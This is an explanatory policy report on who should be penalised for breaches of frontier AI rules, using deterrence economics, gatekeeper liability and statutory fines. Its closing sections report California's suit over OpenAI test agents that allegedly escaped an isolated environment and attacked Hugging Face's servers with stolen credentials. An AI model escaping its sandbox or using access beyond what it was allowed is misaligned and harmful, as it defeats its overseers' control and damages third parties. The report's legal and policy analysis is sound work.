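# Who should be penalised when AI training or deployment rules are broken: developers, compute providers or host governments

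## The parties, the rules and the kinds of penalty

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. During training, a company runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and the model gradually acquires its abilities. During deployment, the company or its customers put the finished model to use. Governments have begun to write rules for both stages, and they need a way to enforce them. When a company trains or releases a model in breach of a rule, a government can penalise that company, penalise the business that rented out the computing power, or put pressure on the state where the machines are located. In this report, a "penalty" is any burden that a government imposes for a breach, from a fine to a tariff.

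### From the chip to the state

The supply chain starts with hardware, and very few companies make it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. A chip supplier is any company that sells or ships AI chips, or servers containing them. It can choose its customers, within the export rules that apply, and stop a shipment, but it has little control over what runs on the chips after they arrive.

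Compute providers rent out computing power for AI. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A provider chooses its customers and can cut one off within moments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use this position: a provider could refuse computing power to a developer without a licence, decline to host a model that breaks the rules, or disable a system that has become uncontrollable. A third party's legal duty to check for, report or refuse to support someone else's breach is called a gatekeeper duty. Airlines already have one, because they must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. How much a provider can learn about its customers' work is a harder question.

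The developer trains the model, or has someone train it, and decides whether to release it. It also decides how large the training run is and how much safety testing to do, and it can halt the run at any point. Few developers work at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems.

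A deployer offers or uses a model that another company developed. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model is a deployer. It decides which customers get the assistant and with what safeguards, and it can withdraw the product, but it cannot undo anything that happened in training.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, develops models and sells applications, so penalising it as a compute provider would also penalise it as a developer. Heim and colleagues address this overlap by counting a company's own data centres as compute provision, so that a developer could not avoid a provider's duties by keeping the work in-house.

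Curl and Rozenshtein's map of the AI industry also includes data suppliers, platforms and end users. None of its seven groups is a government, but two governments matter for penalties. The host government is the one whose territory contains the data centre. It grants the building permit and the grid connection, sets the tax terms, and writes the law that binds the site's operator. It can send in inspectors or close the site. But it has no part in the developer's choices about testing, and it may never learn what a customer is training unless its law requires someone to report it.

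The home government is the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. It can act against the company's executives, offices and bank accounts, and it can order the company to stop a training run abroad, but it would need the host government's consent to inspect the foreign data centre. Heim and colleagues warn that strict oversight in some countries may push AI work towards countries with laxer rules. This gives a host government a reason to be lenient with developers that use data centres there.

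### Training rules and deployment rules

A training rule governs how a model is made. It can set a size threshold above which duties begin, require a risk assessment, or ban certain training runs. Size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

The European Union's AI Act combines a threshold with an assessment. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, tell developers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run, the long first phase that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate crosses the threshold, Article 52 of the Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission,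 and a developer that doesn't may be fined. The duty to assess and reduce risk also applies from the start of pre-training, because the Commission treats this as the beginning of the model's life.

How far this rule governs training is debatable. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company that trained a very large model only for its own use might therefore claim that the Act does not apply. The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation but do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

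Bans on training are further off. Curl and Rozenshtein class even a milder step, a licence for the largest runs, as speculative.

A deployment rule applies to release and use. It can require tests before release, reports of serious incidents afterwards, or limits on who gets access. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million for failing to report a safety incident. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists incident reporting among the duties for models with systemic risk, along with notification, risk assessment and cybersecurity.

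Training and deployment rules call for different responses because they are broken at different times. A developer breaks a training rule inside a data centre, before there is a product and perhaps before any outsider knows. The compute provider or the host government could still interrupt the work. Breaches of deployment rules tend to surface in the market, where customers and rivals can see what the company has released. By then the training is over and closing the training site achieves nothing, although a provider that hosts the model can still take it offline.

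Size thresholds can be hard to apply because it is not always clear which computing counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether the total includes the computing that produced artificial training data. They also doubt that training size tracks danger well. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed that year. They would rather regulate large developers as companies, with coverage depending on something like annual research spending. That would change which firms a rule covers and make its threshold harder to evade, but it would not settle who should be penalised when a covered firm breaks the rule.

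### Kinds of penalty

A fine takes money from the offender and gives it to the state. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to its guidelines page. A company can still choose to break the rule and risk a fine.

A stop order is meant to take that choice away by officially requiring a developer to halt training, withdraw a model or restrict who may use it. *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office can first open talks with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers in those talks binding. These powers concern a model's availability on the market, so they suit a bad release better than a training run in progress.

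A single lawsuit can seek both money and a change in conduct, as California's case against OpenAI does (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times, and that some 700 test agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over two and a half days in July. It seeks $2,500 per violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. The financial penalty could be trivial or heavy, depending on how a court counts violations. Eighty violations would come to $200,000. The court orders may well matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

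Loss of access is a third kind of penalty. A government can bar a company from buying chips, make compute providers drop it as a customer, or shut it out of a market. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a provider can revoke cloud access at once, whereas a company feels a chip restriction only after a lag. Chips the company already owns keep working. Governments that are neither home nor host can also penalise a company by shutting it out of their markets. The AI Act covers developers that sell models in the EU wherever they are based, so a company in California with servers in the Gulf could lose access to the EU market.

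Liability is a duty to compensate the people harmed. In July 2026 a federal court in California approved a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI developer Anthropic and authors whose books it had copied without permission. The law firm Sher Tremonte points out in *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) that the court had found training on the books to be fair use, and that Anthropic's exposure came from keeping pirated copies in a central library. The sum is far above anything in the California statute, but liability requires a victim with a claim. If a developer skips a risk assessment and no harm results, there is no one to sue it.

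The last kind of penalty is a trade measure against a state, such as a tariff, an embargo or a restriction on selling a product to anyone in a given country. American export controls on advanced chips, which date from late 2022, can be either a trade measure or a loss of access, depending on their target. If the US government blocks sales to one named company, that company loses access. If it blocks sales to a whole country, the measure affects every buyer there, including those who broke no rule. Curl and Rozenshtein make a related complaint about chip controls in general, which they say constrain medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons work. Such measures are also not very stable. By March 2026 the Trump administration had changed course on sales to China more than once and was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there.

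### An invented case

A single example can show how these penalties differ. A developer headquartered in country A rents computing power from a provider whose data centre is in country H. The developer starts a training run above a legal threshold without doing the risk assessment the law requires.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Developer's gain from skipping the assessment | $500 million |
| Chance that the authorities catch and penalise the developer | 25% |
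| Price of the computing contract | $300 million |
| Provider's margin on the contract | $50 million |
| Country H's gain from hosting | $200 million a year |

The numbers are illustrative and round to keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of any real company's position. The contract price is at least plausible, since Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 of large workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

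The developer might gain its $500 million by reaching the market some months earlier. The 25% is the overall chance that a breach leads to a penalty, which would be the result if a regulator discovered half of all breaches and won half of its cases. By turning the work away, the provider would lose only its $50 million margin, assuming it would save the other $250 million in costs. It would lose even less if it could quickly rent the same chips to another customer. Country H receives its $200 million through taxes, wages and electricity sales, and the amount is the same whether or not the developer assesses its risks.

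Lawyers often suggest placing a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, a principle that Curl and Rozenshtein discuss as the "least-cost avoider". A provider's refusal of the contract does not produce a risk assessment, even though the provider looks like the least-cost avoider on these figures. Refusing costs it $50 million, while complying with the rule costs the developer $500 million. After a refusal, the developer can take its $300 million to another provider, perhaps in a third country, and skip the assessment there. It could do the same if country H closed the data centre, and would still save the $500 million.

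Only the developer decides whether to carry out the assessment. A penalty on the provider or on country H can influence that decision if it reaches the developer in some form, for instance as a higher price for computing power or as a refusal from every provider able to do the job. The share of a penalty that reaches the party that made the decision is its pass-through. This share may be large or close to nothing, and it can't be inferred from the size of the original penalty. Choosing whom to penalise therefore requires working out whose decision must change and which penalty would reach that party.

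## How a penalty changes a decision

The usual economic account of deterrence treats breaking a rule as a gamble in which the offender keeps its gain if it isn't caught and pays a penalty if it is. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, turned this idea into a calculation. He assumed that people offend when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. He meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery.

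### The basic calculation

Becker wrote the offender's prospects like this:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the gain from the offence, p is the chance of conviction, f is the penalty, and U converts money into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average result, the expression simplifies to Y − pf. A risk-neutral company therefore breaks a rule when its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

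The developer in the invented case gains $500 million by skipping the risk assessment and faces a 25% chance of a penalty. If the fine were $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay $250 million on average and would still profit by $250 million. The fine that removes this expected profit is the gain divided by the chance of a penalty, or $500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion. It is four times the gain because three breaches in four go unpunished, and 2,000 times the $1 million that California's SB 53 allows for failing to report an incident.

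| Chance of a penalty | Smallest penalty that cancels a $500 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 100% | $500 million |

These sums include everything the developer loses when the authorities catch it. If a court confiscates the $500 million gain, for instance, a further $1.5 billion is enough. The penalty must be larger if it comes later. A developer that expects to pay five years after the breach, and can earn 10% a year on its money until then, would need to face a penalty of about $3.2 billion.

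The formula describes a company that considers only money. Becker allowed for other influences, including a general inclination to obey the law, and some developers would do the assessment even without a penalty. The formula also treats the company as one decision-maker, although the manager who skips the assessment may have left by the time the shareholders pay the fine.

### When the developer cannot pay

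A company cannot lose more than it has, however much a court orders it to pay. In law, someone who cannot pay a court award in full is "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

Shavell's model concerns accidents. A potential injurer chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a loss of L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y, because y is the most it can lose. It therefore takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough. It may also start activities that it should have avoided. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant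 capable of causing billions in losses.

Suppose the developer in the invented case has $1.2 billion in assets when the fine falls due. With a 25% chance of being fined, its expected loss can't exceed $300 million, which is less than the $500 million gain. This is true whether the statutory fine is $2 billion or $20 billion. At that chance of a penalty, no fine can deter a developer with less than $2 billion to lose.

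A company can lose more than the cash it holds. A fine that bankrupts a developer also destroys the value of its future business, and investors may put in new money to keep a promising company alive. But if a parent company trains its model through a subsidiary with few assets, and the courts treat the two as separate, only the subsidiary is liable for the fine.

A penalty for skipping an assessment does have one advantage over liability for any harm that occurs, in that it can motivate developers with fewer assets to take care. Shavell compared strict liability, under which injurers pay whenever they cause a loss, with negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless. Injurers start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence, because care removes their liability entirely instead of only making payment less likely. A fine for skipping an assessment works like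 negligence in this respect, since a developer that carries out the assessment owes nothing.

A penalty can be weak because the offender is hard to catch or because the offender cannot pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate these two problems, noting that earlier writers had used the terms for them interchangeably. The distinction matters for policy because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection but not for an inability to pay.

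Shavell reviewed several remedies for the second problem. A government could require parties that might cause harm to buy liability insurance, which works if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they can't, insurance may make customers less careful. For example, a power company worth $200 million has less reason to pay for staff training if it holds a $1 billion policy than if its own $200 million is at stake. A government could instead require a minimum level of assets, say $2 billion for anyone training a frontier model. That would exclude smaller developers who could cover the average cost of the risks they create but not the worst case.

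He also lists direct safety regulation, criminal penalties and extending liability to other parties. Extending liability reduces risk to the degree that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A large compute provider easily has the assets, but its control over a customer's safety testing is doubtful.

### Certainty against severity

A regulator can also compensate for the asset limit by making the penalty more likely. A developer with $1.2 billion to lose will comply if the chance of losing it all exceeds $500 million ÷ $1.2 billion, or about 42%. A regulator that wins only half of its cases would need to detect about five in six breaches to reach that level.

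Curl and Rozenshtein, citing a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, state that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. They conclude that spending money on monitoring AI companies may achieve more than raising statutory penalties. They also expect well-publicised cases to deter other companies by making punishment seem more likely, an effect that may be larger than the penalty's effect on the defendant.

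Becker's theory only partly supports the view that the certainty of a penalty deters more than its severity. For a risk-neutral offender, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Certainty matters more only to offenders who like risk, while severity matters more to those who dislike it. Becker also noted that detection requires paying police and judges, while a fine only transfers money. If all offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would combine a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty.

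The early studies that Becker cites did find that the certainty of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity, but they covered seven serious felonies in American states. How burglars and car thieves respond to penalties is a poor guide to how a company with a legal department will respond. The better argument for certainty in AI is that there is a limit to what a developer can pay. Like Becker's risk-lover, a company that has already staked everything it owns is deterred by a higher chance of ruin but not by a larger fine.

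How certain a penalty can be depends on what the rule requires. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a regulator can easily verify whether a developer submitted a model for review, or whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. It is much harder to verify that a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments. An assessment duty falls between these, because a regulator can quickly establish that a document exists but needs time and expertise to judge the quality of the work behind it. The regulator also needs legal authority and a budget, and without them the 25% in the invented case could be close to zero.

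In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They treat verification and enforcement as separate elements and report that a regime achieves less compliance when either is weak. Their strictest proposal for AI developers combines audits, in-person inspections and whistleblower protection with graduated penalties and the power to suspend operations. In Becker's terms, the inspections raise p and the penalties raise f.

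The certainty of a penalty also affects the choice of whom to penalise. When the wrongdoer is anonymous or abroad, Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in controlling chips and cloud services, because a few companies supply them and a government can reach those companies. They add that where new firms can easily enter a market, rules that bind only the established ones may send customers to less scrupulous suppliers. A compute provider that is easy to find and fine may also be unaware of a breach, such as a customer's failure to write a risk assessment.

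### Who can prevent the breach most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, in his 1970 book on the costs of accidents. He reasoned that this party, if it has to pay for the harm, will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm. For example, a railway can fit brakes for less than it would cost every farmer along the line to build a wall.

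Curl and Rozenshtein apply the principle to an AI system that gives convincing but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about which precaution was cheapest. They lean towards developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, and suggest the principle may point to the user for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest joint and several liability may be appropriate, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the parties responsible.

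Compute providers do not appear in the medical example because the principle compares the costs of measures that work, and renting out chips has little to do with the quality of medical advice. A provider looks like a better candidate for a penalty when the breach is the training run itself, since refusing the contract costs it only a tenth of what the developer would spend on complying.

The comparison changes if refusals sometimes fail. Suppose that a refusal prevents the breach only one time in ten, because the developer usually finds another provider. Providers would then turn away ten contracts, and lose $500 million in margins, for each breach they prevented. That equals the developer's cost of complying, so the provider is the cheaper party only if its refusal works more than one time in ten. This still understates the drawbacks of refusal, because a successful refusal may also deprive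 the public of a useful model, whereas an assessment allows the training to go ahead.

### When a gatekeeper duty is justified

Providers also look attractive under the deterrence formula because a smaller penalty can deter them. A provider that earns $50 million from the contract and faces the same 25% chance of a penalty should refuse once the penalty exceeds $200 million. Deterring the developer takes a penalty ten times as large. Reinier Kraakman's article *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the classic treatment of when to impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. It sets four conditions for imposing this liability.

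A duty on an AI compute provider is justified only if the developer's misconduct is serious and workable penalties on the developer cannot deter it, because the developer is too poor to pay, too hard to catch, or beyond the reach of the courts. If the developer has well over $2 billion to lose and is headquartered in the country that made the rule, a fine on the developer may be enough, and a duty on the provider would add cost for little benefit.

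Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper must also be missing or too weak. The law need not intervene if a provider would turn away reckless customers anyway to protect its reputation, but providers generally have a financial reason to accept them. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A compute provider gains nothing from a skipped assessment itself, but it earns a margin on the training run. Some providers also own shares in their customers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, so they profit when a customer's model reaches the market early.

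Kraakman's most demanding condition is that the gatekeeper can and will reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could take its business. A compute provider meets this condition only if the developer cannot get computing power elsewhere, whether from a rival provider, its own data centre or a company in another country. The provider must also refuse payment to ignore violations, and a developer with $500 million at stake can afford to pay a great deal.

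Finally, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper, here the compute provider, detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that providers charge by use and so already measure how much computing each customer uses. This helps providers spot a very large run, but not find out whether the customer assessed its risks. A rule could require developers to present a certificate before a large run, so the provider would only have to check a document. The quality of the assessment would then depend on whoever issued the certificate.

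According to *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, American law could regulate the internet lightly and still curtail the worst harms because of the companies that carry, host or index other people's material. This is an encouraging precedent for keeping the burden of regulation low. But a platform that receives a complaint can look at the offending post, whereas a skipped assessment leaves no comparable evidence on a compute provider's servers.

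A duty that meets all of these conditions may still be a poor choice. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay on corporate wrongdoing, argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if combining it with penalties on companies and individuals deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives do, and that this is very hard to show. For AI, the calculation would have to include the lawful customers that a nervous provider turns away.

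### Why the choice of target might not matter

One argument, based on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, holds that there is no need to choose carefully whom to penalise. Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain without cost, they will reach the same efficient outcome wherever the law first places a burden. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) defines vicarious liability as a principal's strict liability for an agent's misconduct. Under this rule, for example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing. If both can pay and can foresee the risk, they can adjust wages and promises of repayment until the cost is divided as they want.

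Compute contracts could similarly pass the expected cost of a provider's fine on to the developer. Suppose a government fines the provider $2 billion for hosting a run without an assessment, again with a 25% chance of detection. The provider expects to lose $500 million on such a run, so it charges $800 million instead of the $300 million it charges customers who have done the assessment. Skipping the assessment saves the developer $500 million but adds $500 million to its computing bill. Alternatively, the provider keeps one price and requires an indemnity, a promise that the developer will repay any fine. A 25% chance of repaying $2 billion also costs the developer $500 million on average. Either way, the developer has the same incentive as if the government had fined it directly.

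The same bargaining undermines the smaller $200 million penalty. It costs the provider $50 million on average. If the developer offers an extra $60 million, the provider earns more than its usual margin and the developer keeps $440 million of its gain, so both would rather break the rule. The smaller penalty works only if the provider is unwilling to sell at any price, perhaps because it fears for its licence or reputation. If the provider considers only money, the penalty must again be $2 billion.

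The neutrality argument depends on the parties being solvent, well informed and free to make and enforce contracts. It also depends on market prices that respond to risk, insurance for risks the parties can't carry themselves, and a contract or tax that connects the penalised party to the wrongdoer. All of these conditions are hard to meet in frontier AI.

Secrecy weakens the penalty most. Suppose one large customer in ten skips the assessment and the provider can't tell which one. The expected fine then averages $50 million per customer, and the provider recovers it in full by adding that amount to every bill. The developer that skips the assessment pays the same surcharge as the nine that do it, and doing the assessment wouldn't lower its bill, so the penalty doesn't affect its decision.

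Limited assets weaken an indemnity just as they weaken a fine. If a developer worth $1 billion promises to reimburse a compute provider for a $2 billion fine, it can pay only half. The choice of target then matters, and penalising the provider can be the better choice. A provider that knows it will bear the other $1 billion has a reason to demand proof of an assessment, or money in advance, before it starts the run. Shavell expected this benefit from extending liability to parties with assets and control.

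Frontier computing has few sellers and few buyers, and they may sign contracts that last for years. They negotiate prices privately, and those prices need not follow the expected penalty. A provider tied to an old contract may have to absorb the cost until renewal. A provider that owns part of the developer may choose to absorb it, because a surcharge would hurt its own investment.

Insurance is unlikely to solve this problem. An insurer can't set a sensible premium for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the loss could exceed the insurer's own capital. In Shavell's model, injurers take no care if they must buy full cover and insurers can't observe how careful they are. He also notes that American courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct contrary to public policy. If they treated indemnities for regulatory fines the same way, a compute provider could not rely on a developer's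 promise to repay its fine.

Host governments are the least able to pass on a cost. Country H may have no contract that lets it recover a penalty from the developer. If another state punishes it with a tariff, exporters of food or clothing who have never dealt with an AI company bear the cost. Country H could tax the data centre, but a general tax would raise prices for every customer there, including those who obeyed the rule.

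### Measuring pass-through

These failures all reduce the share of a penalty that reaches the developer. A simple ratio captures the loss:

pass-through = extra cost to the developer if it breaks the rule ÷ penalty on the target

The extra cost must be one that the developer would avoid by complying. In the example with the $50 million surcharge on every bill, pass-through is zero, even though the provider's customers pay for the whole of the expected fine. The deterrence rule then gains a term. A penalty on another party deters the developer when

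chance of the penalty × pass-through × size of the penalty > developer's gain

If the full penalty is passed on, the required penalty is still $2 billion. It rises to $4 billion if half is passed on, and to $20 billion if a tenth is. When a penalty is passed on twice, the shares multiply. Suppose country H recovers half of its penalty from the provider, and the provider recovers half of that from the developer. The developer then pays only a quarter of the original penalty, so the required penalty is $8 billion, or forty years of country H's income from hosting.

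Pass-through can fall as the penalty grows. If the contract caps the developer's indemnity at the $300 million contract price, and the provider cannot recover the money any other way, the developer bears 15% of a $2 billion fine. Raising the fine to $20 billion would reduce that share to 1.5% and leave the developer's expected cost at $75 million. A government that did this because the developer hadn't responded to the first fine would be fining the provider ten times as much without giving the developer any more incentive to comply.

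Pass-through can exceed 100%. If a $200 million penalty leads every capable provider to refuse unassessed runs at any price, the developer loses the whole project, which may be worth billions, so it would do the assessment to regain access to computing power. But if one provider abroad still accepts the job, the developer loses only the cost of moving, and pass-through could fall to a few per cent. A fine on the developer itself has a pass-through of 100%, up to the amount the developer can pay.

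## Fines on developers

In the invented case, a fine must reach $2 billion to remove the developer's profit from skipping the risk assessment. The European Union could fine the largest technology companies that much. California and New York have their own laws for frontier developers, with far lower limits on fines, although an older California law could produce larger sums than either.

### The statutory maximums

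Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (its total sales) in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently either breached its duties under the Act, such as the duty to assess systemic risk, or obstructed an inquiry, for instance by giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. Before deciding, it must hear the company and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

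California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, caps fines at $1 million per violation. They apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, making false statements about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own published safety framework.

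The developer's duty to follow its own framework is the closest match for the invented case, since the developer might have promised a risk assessment there. But SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and leaves most of the standards to the company, so a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The cut would hardly affect the hypothetical developer, which stands to gain $500 million. Even under the original maximum, a 25% chance of a $30 million fine would cost it only $7.5 million on average.

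California also has an Unfair Competition Law, which covers businesses of every kind and long predates frontier AI. It allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025. The table compares the maximum fines with revenue of that size and with the $2 billion fine in the invented case.

| Law | Who acts | Maximum | Share of $400 billion in revenue | Violations needed to reach $2 billion |
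|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $12 billion | 1 |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | 0.00025% | 2,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Attorney general, in court | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.00075% at the higher rate | 668 |
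| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general or local prosecutors, in court | $2,500 per violation | under 0.000001% | 800,000 |

A company with Alphabet's revenue takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds. The state penalties may still encourage such a company to file its reports on time, because filing costs little, but they can't offset a gain of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The EU's cap of 3% of turnover is a weaker deterrent for smaller developers. The maximum fine reaches $2 billion only when a company's turnover is about $67 billion. A developer with turnover of $40 billion faces at most $1.2 billion, so the Commission would have to penalise about 42% of breaches to deter it. If turnover is below about $16.7 billion, the maximum is less than the $500 million gain, and the developer would profit from skipping the assessment even if the Commission fined it every time.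 These calculations assume that the Commission imposes the maximum, which the Act does not require.

### What determines a fine's real size

When a penalty is set per violation, the maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose the invented developer operates for 90 days without the assessment it promised in its framework. SB 53 does not specify whether that is one violation or 90. If a court counted each day, the maximum would rise from $1 million to $90 million, and would reach $2 billion after about five and a half years.

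Small fines per violation can add up to a large penalty. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted more than 240,000 misleading communications under the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising statute. An AI developer may therefore be fined more for public statements that concealed a safety failure than for the failure itself.

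When the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover, it depends more on how turnover is defined than on the number of violations. The AI Act uses worldwide turnover. If a developer sells $80 billion of services worldwide, $20 billion of them in the EU, a 3% maximum is $2.4 billion. It would be $600 million if the Act counted only EU sales. The choice of year also matters for a company that is growing quickly. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is normally the year before the regulator's decision. If the AI Act is read the same way, the maximum fine will double for a developer whose sales double during an investigation.

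Turnover is a poor measure of what some developers can pay. A start-up could raise $3 billion and spend half of it on a training run before selling anything. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be €15 million, even though it had $1.5 billion left. SB 53's penalties wouldn't apply to it because its revenue would be below $500 million.

The regulator must also choose which company in a group to pursue. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "provider", the Act's term for the developer. Article 99, which contains the Act's general penalty rules, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law can cover a parent and the subsidiaries it controls. A developer might use this difference to argue that only the subsidiary's sales count. The fine for Google's AI work could then be a fraction of the $12 billion in the table.

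In American lawsuits, naming more than one company in a developer's group can multiply the penalty. California's case against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Rijo reports that the state named both OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's board. Naming both also gives the state access to more assets if it wins. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida, in a separate suit over harm from ChatGPT, named five OpenAI companies and sought up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General is also pursuing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

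### The Hugging Face incident

California's suit is an early test of how a government can penalise a developer for conduct before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The agents exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet, according to a 4 August letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states. The attorneys general complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that the environment was isolated.

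The agents entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unreported vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

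Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, four months after the attack.

Bonta had reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investors put $366 billion of AI-related venture capital into California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit shows that a developer's home state may act against it even when the state benefits financially from the industry, at least after a very public failure.

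### The legal grounds in California

The state's first ground is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second ground is public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. In its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

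California passed SB 53 specifically for frontier developers, but neither ground in the state's case is SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. But the state has not brought a separate claim for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million.

One reason may be that SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Stealing credentials and breaking into a company's servers may fit neither category. California could instead have claimed under SB 53 that OpenAI departed from its own safety framework or made false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would have had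 to compare OpenAI's conduct with the precise wording of its promises. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements of any kind.

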